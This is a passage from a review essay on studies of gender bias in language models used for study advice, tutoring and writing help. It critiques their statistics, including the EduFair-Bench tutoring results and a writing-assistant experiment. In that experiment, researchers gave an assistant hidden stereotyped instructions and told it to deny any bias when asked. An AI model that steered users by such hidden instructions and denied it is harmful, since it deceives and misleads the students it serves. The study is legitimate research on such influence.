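They write that up to 76 per cent of the bias is already present with grammatical markers alone. This figure is a ratio of two distances, and it does not show how much of the bias comes from grammar and how much from names. Nine of the ten prompts for each name also contained a noun or adjective that can carry gender, so the results with names mostly reflect both cues together. Names alone might have produced nearly the whole effect. The ratios also combine all three perspectives, including the one in which the model plays a student.

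Still, grammar clearly has an effect when no name is present, which earlier work could not show. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Due, Das and colleagues, 2024) gave the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, a child's name and age in English, Danish, Catalan or Hindi and asked for ten things the child could become. Boys' names got more STEM suggestions in all four languages, typically about one more in a list of ten. The published test statistics correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.7 in Danish and 1.2 in Hindi, with the other two in between. In Hindi the wording also changed with gender, so that result can't separate the effect of names from that of grammar.

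Due and colleagues also found a difference like the one between medicine and nursing. Ten-year-old girls and boys with English names got similar numbers of suggestions to become specialised doctors (24 and 25.5), but 13 of the girls' suggestions were for paediatrician, compared with only 3 of the boys'.

Later studies with other cues have mixed results on how much names matter. In *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), the prompts stated the student's gender outright, and three small open models steered women towards social sciences and men towards engineering and computer science. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that requests with hedges, tag questions and other features associated with women's language got simpler and less formal answers, and that the names signed at the end did not explain the difference.

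### Smaller models, newer models and fuller requests

Within a model family, the smaller model generally showed a larger difference. This was true of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, the two Gemini 1.5 Flash models, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, but not of GPT-4.1 nano and mini. Free services often run on small models, so students who don't pay may be more exposed to these differences.

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the most consistent STEM scores of the eleven models and improved on both Gemini 1.5 models, but Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, was among the least biased in the analysis of sectors. A consistent model can still give poor advice, since one that recommended the same five courses to everyone would have a distance of zero.

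Raising the temperature from 0.0 to 0.6 reduced the distances between STEM scores by 26 per cent on average, but reduced the distances on the two axes by less than 10 per cent. Benedetto and colleagues rightly don't recommend it as a remedy. Much of the reduction occurred because every group had more lists with scores near 15.

The details students give about themselves may matter more than any setting. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, had six newer models act as American school counsellors and answer multiple-choice questions about students. A label for the student's background moved the answers by an average of 0.19 on a four-point scale when the description was vague, but by only 0.07 when it gave concrete facts such as grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with no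 significant difference for 13 of 14 groups. These results are only indirect evidence about gender, because the labels combined gender with race and the largest effects concerned family income.

The Italian requests include nothing about the student's interests, so the effect of gender in them is probably close to its strongest. When Due and colleagues added mathematics as a child's favourite subject, all ten of ChatGPT's suggestions were in mathematics, so the name could make little difference. Benedetto and colleagues plan to add students' preferences to their prompts. A girl and a boy who both write that they love physics may well get the same list, but students who already know their interests have less need of the advice.

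## Comparing tutoring conversations with girls and boys

Essay feedback and study advice usually come in one response, but tutoring takes several turns, so a small difference in the first turn can change the rest of the conversation. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five language models tutor the same simulated student, changing only what they told the tutor about that student. They then scored the teaching itself, which goes further than measuring whether the text differs.

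One word in the tutor's prompt gave the student's gender, as in "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." Other versions described the student's first language, immigration background or family income, one characteristic at a time. The tests used existing collections of questions, with 907 questions in mathematics and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry.

Three of the tutors are small open models: Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen trained further to teach. The other two are a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-5 mini, which tutored on only 30 per cent of the questions because of cost. All five date from 2024 or 2025.

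Llama-3.1 8B also played the student. Its prompt describes a struggling, unmotivated student who makes frequent mistakes and often asks for the answer. In the main experiment, the student's prompt doesn't mention gender, so any effect of gender has to start with the tutor. A conversation ends when the tutor states or confirms the answer, or after ten turns.

### Scoring the teaching

A model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, read the conversations and scored every tutor turn on five measures.

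| Measure | The turn scores 1 if the tutor |
|---|---|
| Spotting the mistake | addresses the specific error the student has just made |
| Revealing the answer | gives away the answer or a key step (lower is better) |
| Breaking the problem into steps | asks a concrete sub-question and leaves it to the student |
| Usable next step | leaves the student with a definite task that takes some thought |
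| Tone of correction | softens the correction, for example with "not quite" |

The measures for mistakes and tone apply only when the student has just made a mistake. A conversation's score on each measure is the share of applicable turns that score 1.

Most teachers would recognise four of the measures as signs of good or bad tutoring, but tone is more doubtful. Zhao and colleagues define a good tone as neither discouraging nor falsely validating, yet their scoring rule rewards any softening. In one printed conversation, the student is asked to name a state between liquid and gas and guesses steam. The tutor replies "Exactly! You're on the right track", although the correct answer is a supercritical fluid. The annotators and the judge both gave this reply full marks for tone. If a tutor flattered girls like this more than boys, its conversations with girls would score higher for tone.

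To check the judge, three researchers in AI and education labelled 180 tutor turns. Their agreement with the judge was high. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it was 0.79 for both steps and next steps, 0.87 for revealing the answer, 0.94 for mistakes and 1.00 for tone. However, the researchers seem to have refined the scoring rules on the same 18 conversations, so agreement on new ones could be lower.

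The judge's one known weakness is that it tends to give tutors credit for questions they immediately answer themselves, while the annotators don't. Zhao and colleagues argue that this cannot create a gap between groups because it raises everyone's score equally. That is true if tutors answer their own questions equally often for girls and boys. If a tutor did so more often for girls, it would be doing more of their thinking for them, and the judge's scores would only partly reflect the difference.

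### The rank-biserial correlation

For each question, Zhao and colleagues subtract one conversation's score from that of its counterpart in the other group. They summarise these differences with the rank-biserial correlation, *r*, which depends on the differences' signs and how they rank by size. The table shows an invented example with five questions, where each score is the share of turns with a usable next step.

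| Question | Girl | Boy | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 2 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 3 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 4 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 5 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to W₊ = 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and those of the negative differences to W₋ = 2 + 4 = 6. Then

r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋) = (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.20

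The value of *r* ranges from −1, if every difference favours the boy, to 1, if every difference favours the girl. An *r* of 0.20 means that 60 per cent of the rank total favours the girl and 40 per cent the boy.

*r* is calculated from the ranks of the differences, not their sizes, so dividing all five differences by ten would leave it at 0.20. It therefore measures how consistently a tutor favours one group, but not by how much. The paper's appendices give *r* for every tutor, subject and measure, but not the underlying scores, so an *r* of 0.20 could reflect a gap of 20 percentage points or of one.

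Zhao and colleagues treat an *r* of at least 0.10 in either direction as meaningful. They take this threshold from Funder and Ozer's *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), which describes an effect of 0.10 as small for any single event but potentially important over many. However, Funder and Ozer require that the effect be "reliably estimated".

### What chance alone produces

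Most of the paper's main results are averages of the absolute value of *r*. Chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out in such an average, so it is above zero even if a tutor treats girls and boys exactly alike.

The size of this chance average follows from the standard theory of the test. If there is no effect, and *n* pairs have differences that are neither zero nor tied with one another, *Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Statistic* gives the variance of W₋ as n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. Since r = 1 − 4W₋ / [n(n + 1)], its standard deviation is

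SD(r) = √[2(2n + 1) / (3n(n + 1))] ≈ √[4 / (3n)]

For a bell curve centred on zero, the average distance from zero is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. The table applies this rule to several numbers of pairs.

| Untied pairs | Where this number comes from | SD of r | Average size of r by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 907 | all mathematics questions | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| 500 | all physics or chemistry questions | 0.052 | 0.041 |
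| 272 | GPT-5 mini, mathematics | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| 150 | GPT-5 mini, physics or chemistry | 0.094 | 0.075 |
| 50 | for illustration | 0.163 | 0.13 |
| 15 | the fewest pairs the study allowed | 0.298 | 0.24 |

With fewer than about 85 untied pairs, chance alone pushes the average past 0.10. For at least some measures, the number of pairs that count is probably well below the number of questions. If a tutor softens every correction in both conversations, the difference is zero, so the pair doesn't count. A conversation in which the student makes no mistakes has no score for tone or for spotting mistakes. The paper does not report how many pairs remained.

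This could explain one of the main findings Zhao and colleagues report, that in chemistry and physics the student's background affects tone and the spotting of mistakes more than it affects the other measures. Those are the two measures that apply only after a mistake, so their averages are the most likely to be inflated by chance.

A re-run baseline would settle this, because its averages would include the effect of ties and missing scores without a formula.

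### The gender results

The next table shows the average size of *r* over the five measures when the prompt stated the student's gender.

| Tutor | Mathematics | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.060 | 0.113 | 0.187 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.101 | 0.036 | 0.142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.193 |

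DeepSeek's figures are about what chance would produce. GPT-5 mini's figures in mathematics and chemistry are too, allowing for its smaller number of questions. The high values for Qwen, TutorRL and GPT-5 mini in physics are harder to attribute to chance.

The physics results are more likely due to something about the physics questions, or to a lack of usable pairs, than to the stereotype that physics is for boys. Averaged over the five tutors, physics also had the largest gaps for first language, income and immigration background.

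The individual results for physics, with their signs, show what lies behind the averages.

| Tutor | Reveals answer | Steps | Next step | Tone | Spots mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | +0.005 | −0.049 | −0.049 | −0.099 | −0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.012 | +0.082 | +0.034 | −0.512 | −0.296 |
| TutorRL-7B | +0.040 | +0.116 | +0.060 | +0.203 | −0.293 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | −0.035 | +0.038 | +0.016 | +0.022 | −0.051 |
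| GPT-5 mini | −0.244 | −0.226 | +0.121 | +0.110 | −0.262 |

Qwen's value for tone is by far the largest gender result in the study. About 76 per cent of the rank total went to one gender, a split that would hardly ever occur by chance unless only about twenty pairs were untied.

Unfortunately, the paper does not say which gender it subtracts from which. It lists "female" before "male", so a negative value may mean that girls scored lower, but this is a guess. All five tutors have negative values for spotting mistakes in physics, and three of them are large. Either these tutors overlooked girls' mistakes more often or they overlooked boys' mistakes more often, and a reader can't tell which. (With five measures in three subjects, one would expect all five tutors to agree in sign about once by chance, though not with values this large.)

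The tutors do not consistently favour one gender, whether the boys' scores are subtracted from the girls' or the reverse. Qwen's difference in tone is −0.512 in physics but +0.248 in chemistry. GPT-5 mini revealed less of the answer to one gender in physics, which counts as good teaching, but broke the problem into steps less often for that gender, which counts as bad teaching.

#### The confidence intervals

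The appendices give a 95 per cent confidence interval for every result. Zhao and colleagues say they calculated these with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and records how much *r* varies. The intervals do not look bootstrapped, because each one extends from *r* by 0.10 plus 0.4 times the size of *r*, up to a maximum of 0.28, regardless of the number of questions.

For a usable next step in mathematics, for example, DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini have the same *r* (+0.033) and the same interval (−0.080 to +0.146). DeepSeek tutored on 907 questions and GPT-5 mini on 272, so DeepSeek's interval should ordinarily be narrower by nearly half.

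Under this rule, an interval excludes zero whenever *r* is larger than about 0.17, as it is for 10 of the 75 gender results. The chance formula is a better guide, but it requires an assumption about ties. If no pairs were tied or missing, 15 of the 75 results would be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Ten of those 15 concern tone or the spotting of mistakes, where that assumption is weakest. Some of these tutors probably still taught girls and boys somewhat differently, but the evidence is too thin to say how much.

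### Gender compared with language, immigration and income

Zhao and colleagues conclude that first language and immigration background produce larger gaps than gender and income. Averaged over all tutors and subjects, their published gaps are 0.120 for language, 0.102 for income, 0.097 for immigration and 0.084 for gender. The gender gap is the smallest, but the income gap is slightly larger than the immigration gap, contrary to their conclusion.

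Much of this ranking depends on one tutor, DeepSeek, which had the smallest gender gaps of the five and very large gaps for language and immigration, up to 0.281 for language in physics. Without DeepSeek, the averages are 0.106 for language, 0.106 for income, 0.098 for gender and 0.081 for immigration. It is safer to conclude that DeepSeek responded strongly to language and immigration than that tutors in general do.

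A tutor may rightly use simpler language for students who are learning English, but it should spot their mistakes as often as anyone else's. A difference in tone or in the number of steps is harder to judge.

An earlier study also found relatively small differences by gender. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told nine models about a student and had them choose between explanations of the same subject at different levels of difficulty. Some models also wrote their own explanations. The differences were largest for income and disability and smallest for gender and race.

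That agreement is weaker support than it appears. As printed, the formula that Weissburg and colleagues use divides each group's score by the spread of scores within the same category, so the result reflects how the groups in that category are arranged but not how far apart they are. If all the differences between income groups were ten times as large, the result for income would be the same.

The direction of the difference also varied. GPT-4o chose easier news articles for students described as female than for those described as male, which matches the stereotype about boys' ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B went against the stereotypes when choosing explanations. Either pattern could harm a student, because a text that is too hard can be as useless as one that is too easy.

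### Capable tutors and tutors trained to teach

A more capable model might be expected to treat students more evenly. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern. Llama-3.1 8B, which they consider the weakest tutor, had the most consistent results overall, with only one of its 12 averages above 0.10. Qwen had seven. (They also call Llama the smallest model, although Qwen and TutorRL are slightly smaller.)

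The order is different for gender alone. DeepSeek, the largest of the open models, had the smallest gaps, averaging 0.032 over the three subjects, compared with 0.057 for Llama and 0.120 for both Qwen and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini had fewer questions, so its average would be about 0.07 by chance, against 0.04 for the others. Five models are too few to show whether capability and fairness are related, but these results give no reason to assume that a more capable model will be fairer.

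Llama may also have benefited from tutoring a copy of itself. The student's answers are the kind of text Llama would write, which could make the conversations more predictable and reduce the differences between them.

TutorRL allows a cleaner comparison because it is a further-trained version of Qwen. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rated responses more likely, to train it to guide students without giving away the answer. Across all four characteristics, the average gap in tone fell from 0.294 to 0.163 in physics and from 0.159 to 0.104 in chemistry. But the gap in spotting mistakes rose from 0.102 to 0.165 in mathematics and from 0.150 to 0.212 in physics, and the gaps related to first language grew in every subject. Zhao and colleagues write that the training redistributes bias instead of removing it.

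The training reduced the average gender gap from 0.120 to 0.093, although the gap in mathematics rose. In physics, the gap in tone went from −0.512 to +0.203. By the paper's measure, this is a reduction in bias, but the advantage moved from one gender to the other.

Chance would also make the gaps appear to change. If two sets of results contain a lot of random variation, the largest values in the first set will tend to be smaller in the second, and the smallest will tend to be larger. This probably explains part of the drop in Qwen's most extreme value. However, nobody trained TutorRL to treat groups equally, so there was little reason to expect the gaps to disappear.

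### First names

In another experiment, the "implicit" condition, Zhao and colleagues removed the description and told the tutor only the student's first name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. For names that differed in gender but not in ethnic background, the average size of *r* was 0.091, slightly above the 0.084 for stated gender. In the essay feedback that Tan and colleagues studied, by contrast, names had weaker effects than statements.

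Llama's results show why the figure for names is hard to interpret. In physics, its average was 0.058 when the prompt stated the student's gender but 0.141 when the prompt gave only a name. A name only hints at gender, so it would be strange if it had more than twice the effect of stating gender directly. The test used only one name for each combination of gender and background, so Llama may be reacting to something else about the names.

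The largest values mostly came from pairs of names that differed in both gender and background, such as Michael and Ji-Yoon. Llama's value for these pairs reached 0.205 in physics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two cues reinforce each other, but the same doubts about names and chance apply here.

### When tutor and student have conflicting information

In the third experiment, the simulated student's prompt also included a gender, either "You are female" or "You are male". The tutor's prompt described the student as female or male, which produced four combinations, two of them with conflicting genders.

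In 11 of 15 cases, the gap was larger when the prompts conflicted than when they agreed. For Qwen in mathematics, it was 0.238 compared with 0.073. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the tutor's beliefs about the student are a major source of bias.

That does not follow. Suppose that telling the tutor the student is female changes a score by *t*, and that telling the student the same changes it by *s*. If the two effects simply add up, and the published gaps compare the two combinations within each type, as they appear to, then

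gap when the prompts agree = s + t

gap when the prompts conflict = s − t

The second gap is larger in size whenever *s* and *t* have opposite signs. If the student's prompt raises a score by 0.1 and the tutor's prompt lowers it by 0.1, the gap is 0 when the prompts agree and 0.2 when they conflict, even though the conflict itself has no effect. Swapping the values of *s* and *t* leaves the size of both gaps unchanged, so comparing the gaps cannot show whether the difference comes from the tutor or the student.

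The right comparison keeps the student's gender fixed and changes only the tutor's belief about it. Zhao and colleagues ran all four combinations of actual and believed gender, so they could calculate this from their existing conversations. The count of 11 out of 15 is not strong evidence of a pattern either, since 15 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 12 per cent of the time.

### The simulated student

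With a simulated student, researchers can run thousands of paired conversations without exposing real students to a biased tutor. But the two conversations in a pair are matched only until the tutor first speaks. If the tutor words its opening question differently for a girl, the student may make a different mistake, which may be easier or harder to spot. The gender cue still causes the resulting gap between the conversations, but the gap reflects both the tutor's behaviour and this particular simulated student's reactions.

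Those reactions are probably not very lifelike. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones in online mathematics tutoring. Each model read part of a conversation and wrote the student's next turn. Models given only a prompt produced too many correct answers. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error about 2 per cent of the time. Even when shown an example conversation, GPT-4.1 wrote 10.9 words per turn, while real students wrote 4.1. When a tutor asked whether a student was ready to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", and a model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

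EduFair-Bench instructs its simulated student to make mistakes, which should help with the first problem, but the mistakes are still invented. Scarlatos and colleagues also found that simulated students behaved much alike, while some real students write at length and others sound helpless throughout. Zhao and colleagues simulated only one type, the unmotivated student who wants the answer. A tutor that treats girls and boys alike when they are unmotivated might not do so when they are confident. The simulated student also learns nothing that a later test could detect, so the scores measure whether the tutor followed good practice, not whether anyone learned less.

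Real conversations could replace the simulated student for part of this work. Scarlatos and colleagues used a public collection of about 2,000 tutoring conversations with middle school students. A researcher could stop each conversation just after a student's mistake, tell the tutor that the student is a girl or a boy, and score only the tutor's next turn. Both versions would contain the same real mistake in the student's own words. The test would miss differences that build up over several turns, but it would show much more clearly whether tutors overlook one gender's mistakes more often.

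## Whether students notice a gender-biased writing assistant

In the tests of feedback, study advice and tutoring, researchers analysed what models wrote, which did not require any students to read it. For *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain and colleagues gave university students in Bangladesh a writing assistant with deliberately sexist instructions. They measured whether the bias reached the students' own writing and asked the students whether they had noticed anything.

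### Career plans for a man or a woman

The 123 undergraduates, most of them close to graduating, each read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The plan had to name a suitable career and describe the person's strengths, preferred way of working and likely difficulties. The four biographies each came in two versions that differed only in the name and pronouns. Each biography gave two examples of independent achievement and two of helping or working with others. One graduate, for instance, had built a circuit prototype, started a photography business, helped flood-affected communities and counselled new students.

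Hossain and colleagues randomly assigned students to work without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants ran on Llama-3.3 70B, with different hidden instructions. The researchers told the neutral assistant not to suggest stereotypical jobs. The biased assistant's instructions described men as ambitious and suited to leadership and women as warm and supportive. The researchers told it to recommend jobs to match and to deny being biased if anyone asked. Students with an assistant had to send it at least three messages, and everyone worked in a lab without access to other AI tools.

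### Agentic sentences and stereotyped jobs

Agentic language is about achievement and independence, while communal language is about warmth and relationships. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, labelled every sentence in the career plans as one or the other. The agency score is the share of agentic sentences:

agency score = agentic sentences / all sentences

A plan with 9 agentic sentences out of 15 scores 0.60. The agency gap is the average score of plans about men minus the average score of plans about women.

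The classifier labelled about 92 per cent of sentences correctly in tests on biographies, but it has no neutral category, so it has to label a sentence such as "The first year will be busy" as agentic or communal. Because it was trained on biographies, it could also have learned to treat "she" as a sign of communal language. However, plans that the neutral assistant wrote about men and women scored almost the same, so the pronouns alone probably have little effect.

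The stereotype congruence rate measures which jobs the plans recommend:

stereotype congruence rate = plans whose job matches the stereotype for the person's gender / all plans

A job counts as stereotypically female if women hold more than 60 per cent of them in American labour statistics, and as stereotypically male if men do. Recommending engineering to a man or social work to a woman counts as a match. Recommending photography never does, because about half of photographers are women.

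Some of the matching is odd. Hossain and colleagues put "politician" in the official category of social and community service managers, 74 per cent of whom are women, so a plan that recommends politics to a woman counts as stereotyped. The rate can also be high when men and women are treated the same. If every plan recommended engineering, all the plans for men and none of those for women would count as stereotyped, and the rate would be about 50 per cent.

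### Less agentic plans for women

Before the students took part, each assistant wrote 400 plans for men and 400 for women. The table shows the results for these plans and for those the students wrote.

| Writer | Agency score, men | Agency score, women | Gap | Cohen's d | Stereotype congruence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant alone | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Biased assistant alone | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 1.90 | 74% |
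| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.66 | 45% |
| Students with neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Students with biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 1.51 | 71% |

The gap was not significant for the neutral assistant (p = 0.105) or for the students who used it (p = 0.49). It was just significant for students without AI (p = 0.045).

The biased assistant mainly changed how students wrote about women. Their plans for women scored 0.481, significantly lower than with the neutral assistant or without AI, while the scores of plans for men did not differ significantly between the three groups. In a 15-sentence plan, the drop is about two fewer agentic sentences. The recommended jobs changed more visibly. With the biased assistant, 70 per cent of plans for women recommended a stereotypically female job, compared with 15 per cent with the neutral one.

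Hossain and colleagues report that the gap was significantly larger with the biased assistant than in both other groups. The evidence is clear for the comparison with the neutral assistant but weaker for the comparison with no AI. The gap was 0.242 with the biased assistant and 0.117 with no AI, and the published averages and spreads give that difference a standard error of about 0.07 and a p-value of about 0.09. Students without AI already wrote less agentically about women, which left a smaller difference between them and the students who used the biased assistant.

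It is also unclear how much of the text the students wrote themselves. The researchers asked students whether they had the assistant draft the plan and how heavily they edited its suggestions, but the paper does not report the answers. If many students started from a draft, the experiment largely measures how much of a biased draft survives editing. An employer or teacher would see the same stereotype either way, but the text would be weaker evidence that the assistant had changed the students' ideas about women.

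### No reports of anything unusual

Afterwards, the students could describe anything unusual they had noticed about the assistant's suggestions. None of the 42 students with the biased assistant or the 41 with the neutral one did.

If everyone who noticed something had reported it, a result of 0 out of 42 would mean that fewer than about 7 per cent of such students notice. But the question was optional and open-ended, so a student in a hurry could leave it blank. The word "unusual" also fits stereotypes poorly, because a student who recognised the advice as sexist but expected that from a chatbot would have had nothing unusual to report. The researchers also asked students to guess the study's purpose, but the paper does not include those guesses, which would show how many students had gender in mind.

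Students rated the assistant's influence from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extensively"). The biased group's ratings were slightly lower than the neutral group's, both for influence on the recommended career (3.50 against 3.71) and for influence on the writing (3.90 against 4.07). The standard errors are about 0.28 and 0.23, so differences this small could easily be chance, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. The biased group did not report more influence, even though its plans were far more stereotyped.

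The ratings also show that the students knew the assistant had affected their work, since 4 on the scale means "quite a bit". The students were aware of the influence but did not report its direction, so Hossain and colleagues' description of the result as bias transfer without awareness is imprecise.

Students probably missed the bias partly because each saw only one biography. Counselling is a sensible career for a woman who has counselled new students and helped flood victims, so the suggestion looks suspicious only beside the same biography with a man's name and a recommendation to become an engineer. Asking the assistant would not have helped, because it had instructions to deny any bias. A researcher could test this explanation by showing some students the suggestions for both versions and others the suggestion for only one. If only the first group spotted the stereotype, the missing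 comparison would be the likely cause.

The researchers built this bias into the instructions, and it was far larger than the differences in ordinary feedback, where swapping gendered words had effects with d below 0.3. If students don't report a large bias when they see one case, there is little reason to expect them to spot a much smaller one in a single set of comments. The experiment included only one strength of bias, so we can't conclude from it that small biases also reach students' writing.

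### Assistants without a measurable bias

The neutral assistant's 800 plans put a fairly tight limit on its bias. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its agency gap runs from about −0.004 to 0.042, so the true gap is probably no more than an eighth of the biased assistant's. It also recommended stereotypically male jobs equally often to men and women, in 67.5 per cent of plans for each.

The chatbot in this experiment differed somewhat from an ordinary one because its instructions explicitly ruled out stereotyping. The experiment shows that a short instruction may be enough to avoid visible bias in this task. It doesn't show that the instruction was necessary, because no group used the model without any instruction about gender.

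Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce students' own stereotyping, because 39 per cent of the recommended jobs matched the stereotype with it, compared with 45 per cent without AI. That is possible, but the difference is well within chance (p = 0.656), and the share is slightly higher with the assistant if the threshold for a stereotypical job is 55 per cent instead of 60. The agency gap was also smaller with the neutral assistant than without AI, but that difference could easily be chance too (p is about 0.24), and most of it came from lower scores for men rather than higher scores for women. The researchers acknowledge that, with about 20 plans for each gender in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

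A neutral assistant may leave the writer's own bias in place. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people used a writing assistant to evaluate workers named John and Jennifer. A salary gap between the two appeared with both neutral and stereotypical suggestions, and largely disappeared only when the suggestions went against the stereotype.

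An older study, *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023), found no transfer of bias into students' writing. In the study, 231 students wrote peer reviews of business plans in German. A group of 52 in a classroom got tips from a conventional program. The other 179, recruited online, either had no help or got suggested sentences from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

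They measured bias by checking which words appear near male words and which near female ones:

bias of a word = log(its frequency near male words / its frequency near female words)

A word scores 0 if it appears equally often near male and female words, and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if it appears twice as often near male words. Reviews written without help averaged 0.065, and those written with the three models had averages between −0.099 and 0.115. None of the differences was significant.

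The result is weak evidence about biased assistants, because the suggestions also showed no measurable bias that could have transferred. The online participants all reviewed a plan about ski instruction, so they had little reason to mention men or women. Wambsganss and colleagues point out that a medical case might have produced a different result, since German has separate words for male and female doctors.

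They also found that male names were much closer than female names to words about careers in GPT-2's embeddings, with an effect of 1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2. This association did not show up in the suggested sentences. A stereotype inside a model therefore does not always reach its users, and whether it does may depend on the task.

### Suggestions that match what people expect

Biased suggestions may also have little effect because people would have written the same thing anyway. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people completed short stories on a phone, most of them with a keyboard that suggested the next word. One story began "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". For each story, the researchers steered the suggestions either towards the stereotype, such as a male doctor, or against it.

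The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference compared with no suggestions. The ratio for presidents rose from 14.7 to 34.3, but the ratios and group sizes imply that each set of stories had only three female presidents. Counter-stereotypical suggestions significantly shifted the gender balance in all three stories, although men remained in the majority. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites this study as showing that biased predictive text increased stereotypical content, but the study did not find this for the characters' gender.

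The career plans probably changed more because the assistant could supply whole paragraphs, while a keyboard offers one word at a time. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions affected people's opinions more. Participants in Baumler and Daumé's own study also chose the character's gender, whereas the students in Bangladesh had to write about a man or a woman and could only change the description.

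The keyboard study did not measure awareness directly, but it gives some indication of when people question a suggestion. Participants accepted words that made a detective or president male more often than words that made the character female. In the detective story, they also decided faster about suggestions that made an untrustworthy partner male. If people mostly question suggestions that surprise them, a stereotype has a good chance of going unnoticed. The evidence is mixed, though, because the researchers found no difference in decision times for the doctor or the president.

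Baumler and Daumé also avoided giving anyone only stereotypical or only counter-stereotypical suggestions, because they thought a consistent pattern might reveal the study's purpose. Students who used one biased assistant all year would see such a pattern if they wrote about both men and women and remembered the earlier suggestions. The students in Bangladesh wrote only one plan, so that experiment cannot show whether repeated use would have made them suspicious.

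### When people do recognise bias

People are much better at recognising bias in an openly stated opinion. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), 54 per cent of participants who used a politically biased model correctly identified its bias, compared with the 0 out of 42 above. Some would have guessed right, so the strength of this result depends on how often people also called a neutral model biased.

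The researchers found no significant difference in how much the model influenced participants who identified the bias and those who did not. They warn that this comparison is not a clean experiment, because exposure to the model itself affects who detects the bias. People who said they knew more about AI may have been less affected.

Many people fail to recognise even political bias in a writing assistant. In experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and standardised tests (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' views moved towards the tool's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and most participants denied being influenced (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete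 suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Three-quarters considered the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced (Science News Explores, *Sneaky*). Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift.

Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, surveyed 100 students at a Canadian university, and 89 per cent agreed that AI can be biased. Only 41 per cent said they had experienced it, while 17 per cent said they had not and 37 per cent were unsure. These results suggest that telling students "AI can be biased" may achieve little, because most already know it. However, the answers cover any kind of bias, and nobody could check them against what the chatbots had written.

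One student in the survey had asked ChatGPT about acne without mentioning race and received a reply that began "As you are a Black male". The assumption was easy to notice because it was in the text. When Talukdar and Salmani asked what would help reveal a biased system, only about five of the 34 students who answered mentioned inconsistent or differing responses, and about as many suggested audits or controlled tests. These are the ways of detecting bias that matter when each response looks reasonable by itself.

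Explicit claims about men and women also give readers something to disagree with. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) showed 122 Spanish speakers stereotypes from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", alongside established facts about gender. The median rating was 3 out of 5 for the stereotypes and 4 for the facts. Telling participants that some of the statements came from AI did not significantly change their agreement. Participants may have rated the stereotypes lower because they doubted they were true, not because they were sensitive to bias, but either way they had a claim to judge. Feedback such as "Consider adding an example" contains no claim about women for a student to judge, even if girls receive it more often.

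None of these experiments tests whether students notice biased comments on their own essays. Students know their own essays far better than a stranger's biography, so they may object more readily to a comment that misses the point. But they don't know what the model would have told someone of another gender.

A researcher could test whether students notice gender bias by giving each student comments written for either a boy or a girl, chosen at random, and asking whether the comments seemed to depend on the gender of the person they were written for. A second group would see both sets side by side, without labels. A third group would see two sets written from the same prompt, which would show how often students suspect gender bias when the comments differ only by chance.

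## Why the difference stays hidden in classroom tools

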